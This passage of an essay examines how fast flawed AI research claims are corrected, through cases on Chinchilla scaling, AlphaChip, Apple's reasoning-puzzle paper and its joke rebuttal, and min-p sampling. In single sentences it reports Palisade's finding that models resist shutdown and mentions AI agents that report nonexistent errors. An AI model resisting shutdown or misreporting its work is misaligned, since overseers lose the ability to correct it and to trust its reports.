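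Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to check the fit, but Hoffmann and colleagues had not released the measurements. A figure in the Hoffmann paper showed them as colored dots, and the PDF stored each dot's exact position and color. The positions gave each model's size and number of training operations, which together determine the amount of training text, and the colors gave each model's loss. The color scale had only 256 shades, so the recovered losses were accurate to about 0.01. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 points and left out five models that had trained on unusually little text for their size. Their fit to the other 240 was quite different from the original fit.

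| Fit | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* | Best number of tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | About 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | About 20 |

The two formulas give different results for Chinchilla itself. In the original fit, limited text adds 0.14 to the loss and limited model size adds 0.09, so Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. In the new fit, each adds about 0.08, which is close to the best balance.

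The original paper also reported an implausibly narrow confidence interval. The best model size is proportional to the number of operations raised to the power *a*, where *a* = *β*/(*α* + *β*). Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval for *a* of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide from their 240 points, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required roughly 600,000 training runs.

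Hoffmann's team confirmed the mistake after the analysis appeared in April 2024. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, explained on Twitter that the program fitting the formula had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early each time the team refitted the formula to estimate its uncertainty, so the answers barely moved from their starting values, which made them look precise.

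Rounding made the problem worse. The paper printed *β* as 0.28, but comments in its source file gave 0.2849. Using the rounded value inflates the third term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

The recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter still held, because the other two methods had already supported it and the corrected third method now agreed. But other researchers had used the faulty formula to estimate the carbon footprint of training and the cheapest way to serve a model to users. In their April 2024 summary, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that many such results might need revision, including some from Epoch AI, where they worked.

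The check needed no model training, only a published figure and some curve fitting, so the high cost of the original runs doesn't explain why the error lasted two years. Readers could have noticed in 2022 that the third method disagreed with the other two. Some may have assumed they needed the original measurements to investigate, and there was little reason to try because the main rule looked right.

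The corrected formula is still very uncertain for the most expensive runs. For models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the data were consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so at 10²⁶ operations the best size could be anywhere from about 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters. Reanalyzing the old figure can't narrow that range much, so someone would have to train larger models.

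### Google's chip layouts

A dispute over a Google method for designing chips has lasted much longer, even though each experiment costs only a few thousand dollars. Chips contain large blocks called macros, such as memory units, which engineers must place before they can place the smaller parts and connect everything with wires. Google researchers described a way to place macros with RL in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and in *Nature* (June 2021). The *Nature* paper reported that in under six hours the method produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts on all key measures.

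The method places macros one at a time. It then gets a reward based on a quick estimate of quality, which combines wire length, packing density and wiring congestion. Measuring the finished design's quality takes much longer because commercial software first has to route every wire.

The *Nature* paper promised code on reasonable request, and Google published a version in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that two essential parts, including the one that calculated the quality estimate, were available only as a compiled program, so outsiders could not read their code. The designs in the *Nature* paper came from Google's own AI chips, and the company released only one test design. Cheng and colleagues report in an update to their study that the code and data were still incomplete in November 2025.

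Andrew Kahng, a coauthor of that study, had reviewed the *Nature* paper before publication and praised it in a commentary in the journal. In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the paper saying it was looking into doubts about the results. It retracted Kahng's commentary the next day because he had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). A year later *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum with more details of the method. Google named the method AlphaChip and released a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model's weights.

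By then Cheng and colleagues had rebuilt the missing parts and reported in 2023 that the method did not beat existing ones. Google researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not run the method as published. They said the critics had skipped pre-training (training on other chip designs before the one being tested) and had used half as many GPUs and a twentieth as many of the programs that collect experience for the model. They also said the critics had stopped training too early and tested outdated kinds of chips.

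Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work to answer these objections. They started from Google's checkpoint, used ten times as many collecting programs as before, doubled the length of training and added designs for more modern chips. They still used eight GPUs because Google's documentation recommended that setup. They got better scores than Google's published reference run on the one test design Google had released, which is good evidence that they were running the program correctly.

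The table shows their results for BlackParrot, a public processor design. Google's method and simulated annealing both search for layouts with high estimated quality. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually keeps fewer of those that make the layout worse.

| Method | Estimated cost (lower is better) | Final wire length, relative to the commercial tool | Computing used (CPU-hours, counting a GPU as 10 CPUs) |
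|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 1.057 | 2.06 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, Google's checkpoint | 0.970 | 1.43 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 1.25 | 896 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 1.16 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 1.12 | Not applicable |

Google was partly right about pre-training, since starting from its checkpoint shortened the wires by 31%. But AlphaChip still did worse than every existing method in the table. The human layouts scored worst on the estimate of layout quality that AlphaChip learns to improve, yet they had the second-shortest wires, so that estimate seems to be a poor guide to the finished chip.

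AlphaChip did relatively poorly on BlackParrot. On MemPool Group, a larger design, its wires were only 9% longer than the commercial tool's and slightly shorter than simulated annealing's. Simulated annealing had the best estimated cost in six of nine tests, but AlphaChip with the checkpoint met its timing targets better than simulated annealing in six of the nine. These results don't support the claim that AlphaChip is generally better than older methods, but they don't show that it is useless.

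Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, concluded more harshly that the method was slower and worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. The paper's evidence is only partly independent, because Markov drew on the study by Kahng's group and on an unpublished one done inside Google. As of 2026, a magazine version of the critique carries a notice that the publisher is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

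Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that Google has used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI chips. The method must therefore be good enough to use, but that doesn't show that another method would have produced worse chips. Five and a half years after publication, the *Nature* paper still stands, and Google has published no comparison on public designs. Madden, a critic, told *Communications of the ACM* that if AlphaChip worked, "Google could run the benchmarks themselves".

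The AlphaChip run on BlackParrot from Google's checkpoint cost about $2,100 at the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, and the simulated annealing run cost about $36. Many university groups could pay that. The dispute has lasted because important materials were missing, so Google could answer an unfavorable result by saying that the critics had run the method incorrectly. The critics needed months or years to test each such answer. They still can't test how the method performed on Google's own designs, the subject of the *Nature* paper.

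### Gains that shrink as models grow

Critics who can't afford a large run can test a claim on smaller models, but the result may not hold for larger ones. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favored larger models and less text, and developers followed it before Chinchilla. The Chinchilla team needed 400 training runs to show that the rule was wrong.

In 2024 Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, explained why the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules disagreed. They reproduced Kaplan's result on two collections of text and traced the difference to three choices by Kaplan's team. The team had left out the computation in a model's last layer, which is a larger share of the total in a small model. The other two choices were how long the team took to raise the learning rate (the size of each training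 step) at the start of a run, and how it tuned the training program for models of different sizes. After correcting all three, Porian and colleagues got close agreement with Chinchilla. Each choice looked minor, but their effects depended on model size, so together they greatly changed the predictions for large models.

Something similar happened with optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Most developers have used AdamW, although many papers have reported that other optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers on models of four sizes, from 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

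Most of the gains were smaller than advertised, partly because earlier researchers had often tuned their own optimizer better than they tuned AdamW, or had given both the same settings when those settings suited only one. Some had also compared optimizers before training finished, when an optimizer may have a lead that it later loses.

Even with careful tuning, the best optimizers' advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, from 1.4 times as fast at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A developer who saw only the result for the smaller model would expect to save 29% of the training cost, but the result for the larger model suggests a saving of 9%.

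On a run of 10²⁶ operations, a 9% advantage would still be worth about $13 million, but these experiments can't show whether the advantage levels off, disappears or turns into a loss in much larger models. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1.2 billion parameters takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, nearly 600,000 times fewer than 10²⁶. The original claims may have been accurate for the models tested. Testing several sizes let Wen and colleagues show that the gains shrank as models grew, and it is a much cheaper precaution than one enormous run.

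### Logs, checkpoints and open training

Developers can make their claims easier to check by releasing training logs, which record how the loss changed and how fast the run went. To compare training speeds, Cheng and colleagues used a log that Google had released. Google's run took about 2.3 training steps a second and theirs took 0.9, so they knew to allow about 2.6 times as long. Without the log, they might have stopped too soon and blamed the method. The log is no longer available, so anyone repeating the comparison has to rely on their account of it.

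A checkpoint saves more, because critics can start where the developer stopped. If they doubt a claim about the last tenth of a training run, they can start from a checkpoint saved at 90% and pay for only the remaining 10%. Google's checkpoint let Cheng and colleagues test the objection about pre-training without the designs Google had used. But they couldn't use it to check Google's account of the pre-training, or to find out how well the method would have worked if it had been pre-trained on different designs.

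Even a few numbers per model can be enough for a quick outside analysis. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reported that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about seven times as fast since then. The analysis didn't require repeating the expensive training runs, because it only involved fitting two lines to the published points.

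Outsiders still can't confirm the points, because OpenAI measured loss on a private sample of its own code. The trend is also weaker evidence about ability than it might seem. Radar Digital reports that measures of what the models could do had not sped up to match. Anthropic's data suggest one reason why loss and ability may not change together. RL after pre-training can improve a model without changing its pre-training loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also measured loss on different text, so readers can't compare their loss figures directly.

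Fully open projects release far more. Pythia, the family of models that Heap and colleagues used to test sparse autoencoders, comes with 154 checkpoints for each model and the exact order of its training data. OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, also includes its training text, code and logs. With these materials, a critic can see when an ability appeared during training, or change one part of the data and repeat only the steps that followed. But these projects' training runs are much smaller than the largest commercial ones, so corrections based on them may not apply to frontier models.

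## When is the quick correction itself wrong?

Quick corrections can contain mistakes. In June 2025, a reply to a much-discussed Apple paper appeared within days, and several news sites reported it as a serious rebuttal. One of the reply's objections was right, but another depended on an incorrect formula. The reply's human author soon explained that he had meant it as a joke.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

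*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The researchers used puzzles because they could make a puzzle harder one piece at a time and have a program check every move.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others to the spare peg and later move them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

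In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacked blocks into a given order.

Each model made 25 attempts at every size of every puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude solved nearly every tower of five disks, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of those with eight disks and almost none with nine. Models failed much sooner at River Crossing and Checker Jumping. They usually failed River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves), and they failed Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color (24 moves). Near the point of failure, they also started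 writing less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus took the results as support for his long-standing criticism of language models.

The reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), is dated June 10. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and "C. Opus" was Anthropic's model Claude Opus. They blamed the collapse on the design of the tests. They argued that some puzzles were impossible and others needed longer answers than the models could write. When they asked for a program instead of a list of moves, the models did well.

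### Rivers that nobody could cross

The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible is correct. River Crossing always has a solution if the boat carries at least four people, but a smaller boat that carries *k* people can get at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across. The boat in Apple's larger puzzles carried three people, so at most five pairs could cross. The researchers tested six pairs and more, and counted every failure against the models.

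In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles. They explained that six pairs would need a larger boat, which would change the nature of the problem, but they did not quite admit that the original puzzles had no solution. They also pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, so the collapse remained even without the impossible puzzles.

Opus and Lawsen wrote that models were given zero for correctly recognizing that a puzzle was unsolvable, but they gave no example of a model doing so.

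Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, later used only solvable puzzles to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that Apple had not tested. It had little trouble with two-person boats, the kind Apple had used for three pairs, and it got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Gemini struggled most with five pairs in a three-person boat, where there are few solutions and none follows such a simple pattern.

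### Did the models run out of room?

Opus and Lawsen's objection about length is easy to check using their own estimate of five tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list the moves once | Tokens needed by Opus and Lawsen's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 155 | 4,805 |
| 7 | 127 | 635 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 5.2 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 335 million |
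| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 | 5.4 billion |

The collapse began at seven or eight disks, well within the 64,000-token limit. The solution for eight disks takes up 2% of that limit, and even at ten tokens per move, a model could have written it out 25 times. Solutions for 14 or 15 disks do exceed the limit. The X user scaling01 had made this more modest point, that no model could succeed with more than 13 disks, according to VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not*. Apple later removed all towers of more than 12 disks from the paper.

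Opus and Lawsen reached a much lower limit because their formula, 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)², assumes a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step. Apple's prompt asked for a complete list with each solution the model considered, which takes far fewer tokens. Opus and Lawsen also miscalculated. With 64,000 tokens, the formula allows six disks, but they reported "7–8", which matched the point where the models had failed. DeepSeek-R1 had solved some eight-disk towers with at most a fifth of the tokens the formula requires.

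The position of the errors also counts against the objection. With eight disks, a model typically made its first illegal move around move 40 or 50 of 255. A length limit cuts an answer short, but the moves before the cutoff can still be correct. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested Claude and DeepSeek models on the same puzzle with a limit of only 30,000 tokens, and no answer ran out of space.

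A better version of the objection is that the models stopped when they could have continued. Lawrence Chan of METR reran the Hanoi test and published the results on June 11 in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. From nine disks on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full solution was too long, gave the correct general method, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. This explains well why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles, but it explains less about seven and eight disks, where accuracy was already falling.

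Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried to remove answer length as a factor by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one had ended. It still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. The researchers concluded that the length of the answer could not be the whole explanation. But splitting up the task may have made it harder in another way, because a model that starts mid-solution without its earlier moves has also lost its plan, an objection scaling01 had raised to a similar test.

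### A program is not a list of moves

In their own experiment, Opus and Lawsen asked several models to write a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They reported "very high accuracy" but gave no score or number of attempts, and they conceded in a footnote that they had made too few attempts to draw firm conclusions.

Even a perfect score would not have contradicted Apple's measurements. Writing the program requires knowing the standard method, which is in many textbooks, while listing the moves requires applying that method hundreds of times without a mistake. The computational linguist Sukhareva, in *On Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models had probably memorized the program. Apple had also given models the method for the Tower of Hanoi and found that they failed at about the same point, so the researchers already knew that the models had trouble carrying it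 out.

Shojaee and colleagues later repeated this test with Checker Jumping and again found no improvement. That result is weaker than they suggest, because the algorithm they supplied tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that followed it faithfully would still have had to search for the solution.

The programs do count against Apple's broader conclusion. Chan argued that a model that can explain the puzzle and write code to solve it understands something about it, and that he could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either. Apple had not tested any people. Shojaee and colleagues answered that a teacher who sets an integration problem wants to see whether the student can solve it by hand rather than with software. Both positions are reasonable, but puzzle scores cannot settle the dispute because it is about what counts as reasoning.

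### A joke that people believed

The reply had other signs of haste. Its bibliography listed Apple's paper under the catalog number of DeepSeek's R1 paper, and its acknowledgments included thanks to the people who had found mismatched parentheses in an earlier draft.

On June 13, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called the reply to Apple's study a detailed rebuttal and repeated its claim that the models were "already bumping up against their token output ceilings" at eight disks. VentureBeat reported the same argument, after noting that its staff were not machine learning researchers. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* at first attributed the reply to Anthropic because the company was listed as Claude's affiliation, but has since added a correction.

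Lawsen then wrote an essay about what had happened. He had intended "obvious satire", according to a passage that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* on June 16. A researcher had since told him that conferences regularly receive submissions of about the same quality. He called going viral "kind of scary", according to The Decoder.

People could learn within a week that the reply was unreliable, but some researchers either did not hear or did not mind. In a version of their paper dated September 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe Lawsen as leading the defense of reasoning models. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning* presented the token argument in October as an ordinary scientific criticism. Both papers tested the argument before relying on it, which most people who shared the reply had not done. Even as a joke, the reply raised a question worth testing, and its point about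 impossible puzzles was correct.

### Small errors add up

The most likely explanation of the Hanoi collapse is that small errors add up over many moves, rather than that the model can't reason or runs out of space. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. It would complete 73% of five-disk towers, 28% of seven-disk towers, 8% of eight-disk towers and about one ten-disk tower in 29,000. Accuracy appears to collapse even though the model is equally reliable on every move, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves it must get right.

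*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk solution. The researchers labeled the disks in a random order so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy fell as they asked for more moves, and the decline matched what an accumulation of small errors would produce. Opus and Lawsen had included a similar calculation in their reply but dismissed it, arguing that models can recognize their own limits and adapt.

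Apple has some opposing evidence. DeepSeek-R1 failed slightly earlier when the researchers set its temperature to zero. That makes random word choice an unlikely cause, though a model can also make small errors without any randomness. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, which a constant error rate would not predict. The habit Chan noticed, of giving up and writing an unreasoned answer, may partly explain this.

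If models fail these puzzles because they make errors, catching the errors should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built around language models and designed to eliminate mistakes. It solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. This is strong evidence against the idea that such puzzles expose a fundamental barrier for systems built from language models, although a model working alone may still fail.

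Newer models do better on some of these puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (April 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeeded at Blocks World, and that 3.0 Pro's reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan instead of shrinking. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles and still found limits as the puzzles grew. Developers have since replaced those models, so neither study is strong evidence about the best current ones. In practice, a model that can run code can solve a tower of any reasonable height by writing a program.

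Later work has partly upheld a finding that many people dismissed in June 2025. Models did fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at around eight disks, and the token limit was not the reason. Palisade's claim that models resist being shut down also partly held up against criticism that year.

### Why did so many people accept it?

Speed was part of the problem, but a careful check would not have taken long. Multiplying 255 by five is enough to cast doubt on the token argument, and Chan had rerun some of the experiments by the time he published, a day after the date on Lawsen's reply. The rush probably did more harm among people who passed the reply on, since a news site that reports a rebuttal on the day it appears has little time to find someone who can judge it.

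Readers also seem to have held the reply to a lower standard than the paper. Apple had run 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a program. Opus and Lawsen replied with results from a different task and didn't state how many attempts they had made. A forum reader had caught the weak point in the critique of seven RL papers, but news reports about the Apple dispute had no such exchange attached.

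The impossible river puzzles probably did the most to make the other criticisms believable. They were a real, embarrassing mistake that anyone could understand. But Apple used four puzzles, and the reply did not mention one of them, Checker Jumping. Models failed there on a solvable puzzle with a 24-move answer, so neither impossibility nor length can explain that failure. Chan was more careful but also went beyond his evidence. He investigated two of the four puzzles and wrote that he would be surprised if the others didn't have similar problems.

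Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blamed the experimental setup that month. Several replies that agree can look like independent confirmation even when they repeat one another's arguments. Willison wrote at the time that he had seen enough well-reasoned rebuttals that he didn't feel the original paper was worth digging into. That is a sensible way to ration attention, but it works only if someone else has checked the rebuttals. AI agents that report nonexistent errors will make such checks more necessary.

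Finally, many readers already knew which answer they wanted. Willison thought that Apple's title had attracted people who considered language models overhyped, and Chan blamed those who had promoted the paper because it suited their story. The reply gave the other side something to share. When it turned out to be a joke, Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, wrote that Apple's conclusions still looked "basically correct". He had other arguments for that view, but the failure of a bad rebuttal did not support it. The river puzzles were still impossible, and eight disks still fit easily within the limit, whether or not the reply was a joke.

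## How common are corrections within weeks, and do they last?

People remember the case against the GPT-4 exam paper partly because three students made it in a day. An error that takes three years to find rarely makes a good story, and an error that nobody has found can't become one. The famous episodes therefore show how fast a correction can be, but we can't use them to estimate how common fast corrections are.

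### What the famous cases leave out

Suppose 100 popular claims are wrong. Critics correct ten of them within a month and ten more after about three years, and nobody has found the other 80 errors yet. Half of the known corrections were fast, but only a tenth of the wrong claims were corrected quickly.

A list of known cases will also make recent corrections look faster than old ones, even if the speed of correction hasn't changed, because any slow corrections of recent claims haven't happened yet. For example, if a claim from October 2026 was corrected by early December, the correction took about two months or less.

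A proper measurement would take a random sample of claims, find out which were wrong, and record when, if ever, each of those was corrected. The ICML 2026 challenge did something like the first two steps and found a falsified or contested claim in about 23% of papers, but participants chose what to test and some verdicts were wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues say that peer-reviewed evidence on critiques of published work is scarce, and that their case for a refutations track relies partly on anecdotes and personal experience.

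Their examples are still useful because they picked prominent papers that other researchers had contested, some quickly and some slowly. One of ICML's outstanding papers of 2022 claimed that condensing a dataset before training gives models that are both accurate and private. Critics replied the same year that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline. Errors in deep reinforcement learning lasted longer. A 2021 paper re-evaluated over 16 high-profile publications, some six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements they had seemed to be.

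Another correction took four years. A 2018 paper in *Nature* claimed that artificial networks trained to keep track of their own position develop the same activity patterns as mammal brains. In 2022 Schaeffer and coauthors showed that researchers had subtly built the patterns in. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a blog post about a later dispute, Schaeffer (2025) recalls that more than a dozen people then wrote privately to say they had also failed to replicate the work. Apparently most of them had kept the result to themselves.

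### Retesting many models at once

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (April 2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested a group of recent open-weight models under the same conditions, which makes the study closer to a survey than most critiques are.

They first measured how much the same model's score varies, using nine models and three sets of mathematics problems. A language model picks each token partly at random, and the seed is the number that fixes those random choices. The researchers ran each test with 20 seeds and also varied other settings, including top-p, which restricts the model to its most likely tokens.

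| What changed | Largest reported effect on a model's score |
|---|---|
| Seed | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature | 15 points |
| Top-p | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 for one model, none for another |

Much of this comes from how small the tests are. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points and one lucky answer can look like progress. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. The developers of the methods they compared had used between 1 and 64 runs.

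They then retested the trained models, running each small test ten times with the settings that suited each model best. The table shows average scores for five of the models before and after training.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (RL) | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% → 29.7% | 22.3% → 24.7% | 84.9% → 84.2% |
| DeepScaleR (RL) | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% | 84.9% → 87.8% |
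| Oat-Zero (RL) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% | 64.3% → 79.4% |
| Open Reasoner Zero (RL) | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% | 64.6% → 83.9% |
| OpenThinker (worked solutions) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% | 77.1% → 88.3% |

Seven of the retested models were made by applying reinforcement learning to the same small DeepSeek model to make it more accurate. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better than that model across the benchmarks. None of the three Open-RS models was significantly better, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Training on worked solutions from stronger models, as OpenThinker's developers did, held up best in the retests.

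One success in seven suggests that overstated gains were common in this part of the field, but it isn't a rate for the whole field, especially as three of the seven came from one team. The correction was also fairly quick. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so claims about models trained from its offshoots were at most about three months old when they were corrected.

Liu and colleagues trained a model, Oat-Zero, with their corrected version of GRPO and reported that it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues got an average of 28.0%. The standard deviation between runs was only 3.1 points, so an unlucky set of seeds can't explain the gap. Differences in settings probably matter more, since Liu and colleagues had tested the model once, at a temperature of 0. Their correction of the "aha moment" didn't depend on the 43.3% score, but critics' own scores evidently need checking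 too.

A few weeks later, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu used the table's 64.3% as the baseline in their criticism of seven RL papers. Prabhu worked on both studies, so the baseline was independent of the criticized papers but not of the critics.

### Findings that expire

A claim can also stop being true because the models change. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a study, posted on November 2, 2026, in which Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings no longer held or had become much weaker.

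A finding can go out of date without any error being corrected. Researchers who reported that language models invent references were right about the models they tested, even though the rate in the best current models is at or near zero. The computer scientist Mark Finlayson told Axios that someone may release a system next week that "outperforms your result or invalidates your result". A better system makes a result out of date, but the result is invalid only if its evidence was flawed.

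New models can make it harder to tell whether an earlier finding was correct. Suppose a 2024 study found that a model reasoned worse when questions contained spelling mistakes, and current models show no such effect. The old model may have had this weakness, or the study may have found a false effect because of a bug. Tests on new models would look the same either way, so someone would have to rerun the study on the original model, if it is still available. Few people will do this once the answer no longer affects their work, so some errors will probably never be found.

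Findings that persist aren't necessarily sound. A questionnaire that pushes a chatbot into giving political opinions, like the one in the 2023 study of ChatGPT's bias, could keep showing bias in every new model.

Some kinds of findings should last longer than others. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, notes that if GPT-4o does slightly better with one prompt than another, we can't assume that GPT-5.4 will too. Reiter expects qualitative insights, such as what models get wrong and what users need, to keep their value much longer. Likewise, the verdicts in *A Sober Look* on small models from early 2025 matter less every month, but a one-question difference on a 30-question test is still too small to show which model is better.

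Slow publication makes the problem worse. Turner cites an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One* that reported that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on some kinds of biology questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner has no complaint about the study's design and advises researchers to post results like these before peer review. A correction that takes two years, as Chinchilla's did, will also often come too late, because the finding is already out of date. Chinchilla's rule for training models was an exception because it was general enough to outlast the models it came from.

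### The min-p dispute

The dispute over min-p sampling is an example of critics challenging a paper that had already passed peer review. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Before a model picks its next token, a sampler can discard the unlikely ones. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a fixed total, such as 90%. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction, such as a tenth, of the most likely token's probability.

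Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p keeps the first three, which add up to 90%. Min-p sets its cutoff at a tenth of 80%, or 8%, and keeps only the first. If the most likely token had a probability of only 10%, the cutoff would fall to 1% and min-p would allow more variety. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p makes text better and more diverse, especially at high temperatures. Their paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025 and earned an oral presentation.

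A Stanford doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to suspect that all the samplers were about equally good. The student told Schaeffer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then published a critique, also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, in June 2025, 11 months after the min-p preprint.

In the original paper's main human evaluation, 54 people rated stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The paper said that min-p "consistently" beat top-p. It left out a third of the scores in the public data, which were ratings for plain sampling, a method that discards no tokens. Its statistical test also pooled every setting, including one in which top-p kept so few tokens that its stories were nearly identical.

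The critics left out that setting and ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with each rival at three temperatures on both measures. Min-p was significantly better in five. But running 12 tests gives a good chance of at least one false positive, and after the standard adjustment for this, only one result was still significant.

That is enough to reject "consistently", but not to support the critics' stronger statement that their reanalysis "demonstrates" that min-p did not outperform the others, because a test can miss a small difference. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, though often by very little. At a temperature of 1, its quality score was 8.02, against 7.96 for plain sampling and 7.67 for top-p. The study couldn't settle much either way, because everyone read the same three stories for each setting. The ratings show quite precisely which of those stories people preferred, but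 they are weak evidence about other stories generated with the same settings.

After hearing the criticism, Nguyen and colleagues ran a second study with full-length stories, better settings for top-p and different software. The first study's software had applied the temperature after discarding tokens, which weakens a sampler's effect. The table gives the second study's results for the looser cutoffs.

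| Temperature and measure | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, quality | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 1, diversity | 6.50 | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| 2, quality | 1.30 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 2, diversity | 1.33 | 1.37 | 7.80 (5.80 according to the critics) |

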